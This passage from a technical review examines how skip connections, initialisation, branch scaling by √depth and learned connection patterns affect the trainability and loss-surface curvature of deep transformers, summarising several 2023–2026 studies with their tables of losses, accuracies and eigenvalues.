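Σ_l(i, j) = exp(−γ_l |i − j|),

and factor this matrix as Σ_l = L_l L_lᵀ, where L_l has only zeros above its diagonal. Setting the attention matrix of block l to L_l L_{l−1}⁻¹ makes neighbouring factors cancel, so the product over all blocks gives the target exactly, provided that the original tokens are unrelated. With their usual final value of γ = 0.005, tokens 100 positions apart end up with a similarity of 0.61 and tokens 500 apart with 0.08. The query weights W_Q start at zero, so attention at first depends only on position and becomes sensitive to content during training.

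With this method, transformers without skip connections or normalisation trained at three depths. The table gives their training losses:

| Training steps | 36 blocks | 72 blocks | 108 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3.12 | 3.25 | 3.42 |
| 400,000 | 2.66 | 2.67 | 2.78 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.20 | 2.11 | 2.21 |

Greater depth slowed training at first, but the 72-block network eventually overtook the 36-block one, and the 108-block network almost caught up. This steady recovery fits slow progress along badly conditioned valleys better than it fits an optimiser stuck in a chaotic region, though the researchers did not measure curvature. On C4, a larger collection of web text, a 32-block version needed about five times as many steps as a standard Pre-LN transformer to reach the same training loss.

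Attention seems to need its skip connection more than other layers do. Ji, Saratchandran and colleagues, in *Always Skip Attention* (2025), studied vision transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens. Attention failed to train without its skip connection, while the other parts still worked without theirs, though less well. The small convolutional network ConvMixer-Tiny lost no accuracy on three datasets when they removed its skip connections. The paper's supplement relates this to the conditioning of a layer's input, which a convolution can worsen only by a factor that does not depend on the data.

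*Simplifying Transformer Blocks* (2023) covers the milder case of removing only the attention skip connections. This slowed training even when the attention matrices were designed to prevent collapse. If every token starts by attending only to itself and there are no MLPs, the transformer is initially a plain linear network, a product of weight matrices. Preventing collapse therefore doesn't remove the optimisation problems of plain linear networks.

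Better starting weights can make up for much of what a transformer loses without skip connections. *Cutting the Skip* (Ji, Martens and colleagues, 2025) analyses the Jacobian of a block, the matrix that describes how the block's output responds to small changes in its input. It shows that skip connections improve the Jacobian's conditioning and that a suitable initialisation can recover this benefit. *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by an overlapping group, reports that transformers initialised this way train as efficiently as standard ones, but that the method struggles beyond 12 layers.

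For 24-layer language models, the 2026 paper combines orthogonal starting weights with an attention softmax whose sharpness changes with depth. It also replaces the usual optimiser, AdamW, which had increasing difficulty as the networks got deeper, with KL Shampoo, which rescales whole weight matrices. All models trained for 50,000 steps on about 13 billion tokens:

| 24-layer model | Optimiser | Average accuracy on eight tests |
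|---|---|---|
| With skip connections | AdamW | 0.449 |
| With skip connections | KL Shampoo | 0.452 |
| Without | KL Shampoo | 0.435 |

Guessing would score roughly 0.35 on these multiple-choice tests, so the gap of 0.017 is about a sixth of the best model's improvement over guessing. Training was also slower, at 1.70 steps per second compared with 4.77 for the standard model with AdamW. Most of the slowdown comes from the optimiser, because the same network ran at 4.60 steps per second with Muon, though it reached a higher loss. The researchers accept the lower score and slower training because the network tolerates low-precision arithmetic better. With 8-bit weights and 6-bit activations, it scored 0.414, while the KL Shampoo model with skip connections fell to 0.348.

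As with K-FAC in convolutional networks, a stronger optimiser could train networks that a simpler one trained badly. This again suggests ill-conditioning, but only indirectly, because Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues measured losses and the distribution of activations, not the Hessian.

Other recent designs avoid the problem in ways that do not carry over directly to language models. *Orthogonal Self-Attention* (2026) replaces softmax attention, but the replacement does not work when each token can attend only to earlier tokens, as in most language models. *Should We Skip Diffusion?* (2026) removes the skip connections inside an image generator's encoder but gives the decoder direct access to features from several depths, so some information still bypasses layers.

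### Dividing the branches by the square root of depth

Transformers with skip connections also become harder to train as they get deeper, unless something limits the size of the branches' outputs. A common choice is to divide each branch's output by √L, where L is the number of blocks. Each block then multiplies the variance by 1 + 1/L instead of 2, so over all blocks the variance grows by a factor of at most e (about 2.7) instead of 2^L.

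The residual chain of single weights shows what this does to curvature. With the scaling, its loss is

½((1 + w₁/√L)(1 + w₂/√L)…(1 + w_L/√L) − 1.5)².

Every derivative with respect to a weight brings a factor of 1/√L, so each entry of the Hessian at zero weights shrinks by a factor of L. The largest eigenvalue falls from (L + 1)/2 to (L + 1)/(2L), which hardly depends on depth:

| Weights | Largest eigenvalue, unscaled | Learning-rate limit 2/λ | Largest eigenvalue, scaled | Learning-rate limit 2/λ |
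|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10.5 | 0.19 | 0.525 | 3.8 |
| 56 | 28.5 | 0.070 | 0.509 | 3.9 |
| 110 | 55.5 | 0.036 | 0.505 | 4.0 |

The scaled chain also makes the same progress per step whatever its depth. With a small learning rate η, each step moves each weight by 0.5η/√L, and the L weights together change the output by about 0.5η. A learning rate that works for 20 weights therefore also works for 110. In the unscaled chain, a rate near the limit for 20 weights would be about five times too large for 110.

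Noci, Meterez and colleagues (2024), in *Super Consistency of Neural Network Landscapes and Learning Rate Transfer*, tested whether this holds throughout training. They combined the 1/√L factor with a recipe that adjusts the output and the learning rate to the network's width. In convolutional residual networks with one layer per block, the largest Hessian eigenvalue followed almost the same course at every depth, which they call super consistency. The best learning rate also stayed the same, so one could tune it on a shallow network and use it on a deep one. The loss curves still drifted apart, because larger networks fitted the data faster.

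Without the 1/√L factor, the initial curvature grew with depth. The best learning rate fell from 0.53 at depth 3 to 0.068 at depth 24, and deeper networks diverged. Gradually raising the learning rate from zero helped, as it did in the experiments of Gilmer and colleagues.

The result does not fully extend to transformers, whose branches contain several layers. When Noci and colleagues put two layers into each convolutional block, the eigenvalue curves separated and the best learning rate changed with depth. They explain that in a very deep network each branch needs to change only slightly, so the layers within it barely learn new features, and how much they learn depends on depth. In vision transformers and the language model GPT-2, the largest eigenvalue was also not super consistent across depths, and learning rates transferred imperfectly. A two-layer transformer did show super consistency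 across widths.

Even where the largest eigenvalue is the same at all depths, it is little evidence of how rough the loss surface is further from the current weights. The eigenvalues may also match partly because the networks were trained at the same learning rate, which influences the eigenvalue, as Noci and colleagues acknowledge.

### Formulas for curvature and convex-looking loss curves

In *Closing the Curvature Gap*, Petrov, Kiselev and colleagues (2025) derived an exact formula for the Hessian of one Post-LN block, including its skip connections, and upper bounds for the attention layer alone. The bound grows with the sixth power of the input's size for the query and key weights, and with the fourth power for the value weights. Doubling the input could therefore raise the bound 64-fold for queries and keys. Petrov and colleagues see this as a reason to normalise before attention, as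 Pre-LN does. However, the true curvature may be smaller than these bounds, and the formula covers only one block, so it does not show how curvature changes when many blocks are stacked.

A different kind of evidence comes from loss curves. For SGD with a constant learning rate η on a convex surface, the average loss over T steps is at most

L* + D²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2,

where L* is the lowest loss, D the distance from the start to the minimum and G a limit on the size of the gradients. Bu, Xu and Mao (2026), in *Convex Dominance in Deep Learning I*, used a more detailed version that covers changing learning rates, and fitted the three constants to real training runs. After a short initial period, it predicted the losses of ResNet-18 and of GPT-2 with 124 million weights very well, with R² (the share of the variation that the formula accounts for) at 0.95 or higher.

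This shows that training can progress as it would on a convex surface, but not that the surface is convex. The fitted constants no longer represent actual distances or gradient sizes, and Bu and colleagues point out that even the original proof needs its convexity condition only along the optimiser's path. The loss could be rough everywhere else. They also cite studies that found convex-looking slices around trained language models such as LLaMA, Qwen and Mistral. These models all have skip connections, and as with image classifiers, a smooth slice can hide many downward directions.

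### New patterns of skip connections

Some recent work keeps skip connections but changes which layers they bypass. In *ANCRe* (2026), Zhang, He and colleagues begin with a three-layer linear network with one skip connection. If the connection bypasses only the first layer, then from some small starting weights the loss can fall no faster than in proportion to 1/t², where t is training time. If it bypasses the first two layers, the loss falls exponentially from any sufficiently small starting weights.

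With one weight per layer, the first network computes w₃w₂(w₁ + 1)x. When all the weights are zero, all its slopes are zero because each contains w₂ or w₃ as a factor, so this network starts beside a saddle. The second network also has one skip connection, but it computes w₃(w₂w₁ + 1)x, which has a non-zero slope with respect to w₃ at zero weights, so it does not start beside a saddle.

For transformers, Zhang, He and colleagues let the network learn the pattern. Each block receives a weighted average of the original input and the outputs of all earlier blocks, with weights that training adjusts. This adds only 300 parameters to a 24-block model. They compared the method with hyper-connections, which replace the single skip path with several parallel streams (four here) and learn how to mix them, and with mHC, a version that restricts the mixing. The table gives perplexity on validation text,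 which is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better:

| LLaMA model | Blocks | Standard | Hyper-connections | mHC | ANCRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million weights | 8 | 30.39 | 29.86 | 30.21 | 29.62 |
| 130 million | 12 | 25.07 | 24.51 | 24.62 | 24.48 |
| 350 million | 24 | 19.00 | 18.58 | 18.93 | 18.32 |
| 1 billion | 24 | 16.64 | 16.38 | 16.14 | 15.41 |

ANCRe reached the standard model's perplexity in 34% fewer steps on average and reduced training speed by less than 1%, while hyper-connections reduced it by about 56% and 31% in the 24-block models. Zhang, He and colleagues argue that ANCRe helps more in deeper networks, but perplexity fell by 0.68 and 1.23 in the two largest models, which have the same depth. Something other than depth, such as model size or the amount of training text, must explain that difference.

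A new model trained with the learned connection weights frozen kept almost all of the improvement, so the pattern itself matters. A fixed pattern that connected each block only to the first and the previous one did worse than the standard design. Zhang, He and colleagues cite Li and colleagues' pictures of loss surfaces as a reason why skip connections help. But their own experiments measure performance, speed and memory use, not curvature, so the results don't show whether the better patterns also have smoother loss surfaces.

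### Which results describe the surface

Only two of these groups examined the Hessian itself, and neither compared transformers with and without skip connections:

| Study | Deepest transformer | What it measures or derives |
|---|---|---|
| Bobby He and colleagues | 108 blocks | Similarity of tokens before training, loss |
| Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues | 24 layers | Loss, accuracy, distribution of activations |
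| Zhang, He and colleagues | 24 blocks | Perplexity and other measures of performance, speed and memory use |
| Qin and colleagues | 1 layer | Convergence rate |
| Petrov and colleagues | 1 block | Hessian formula and upper bounds |
| Noci and colleagues | Several depths of GPT-2 and vision transformers | Largest Hessian eigenvalue during training |

*Cutting the Skip* studies the Jacobian of a block, and therefore how well conditioned the signals and gradients are, rather than the shape of the loss. None of this work shows that a transformer's loss surface changes from smooth to rough as blocks are added.

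The closest measurement comes from convolutional networks and suggests the opposite. When Noci and colleagues removed the skip connections, the networks quickly became untrainable as depth increased, and at depth 24 the largest eigenvalue fell towards zero at the larger learning rates. If rank collapse similarly removes the gradients of attention weights, a deep transformer without skip connections probably starts on a plateau, though the surface could still be rough further away. Researchers could check this by plotting filter-normalised slices and eigenvalue maps around the initial and trained weights of Bobby He and colleagues' networks with 36, 72 and 108 blocks.
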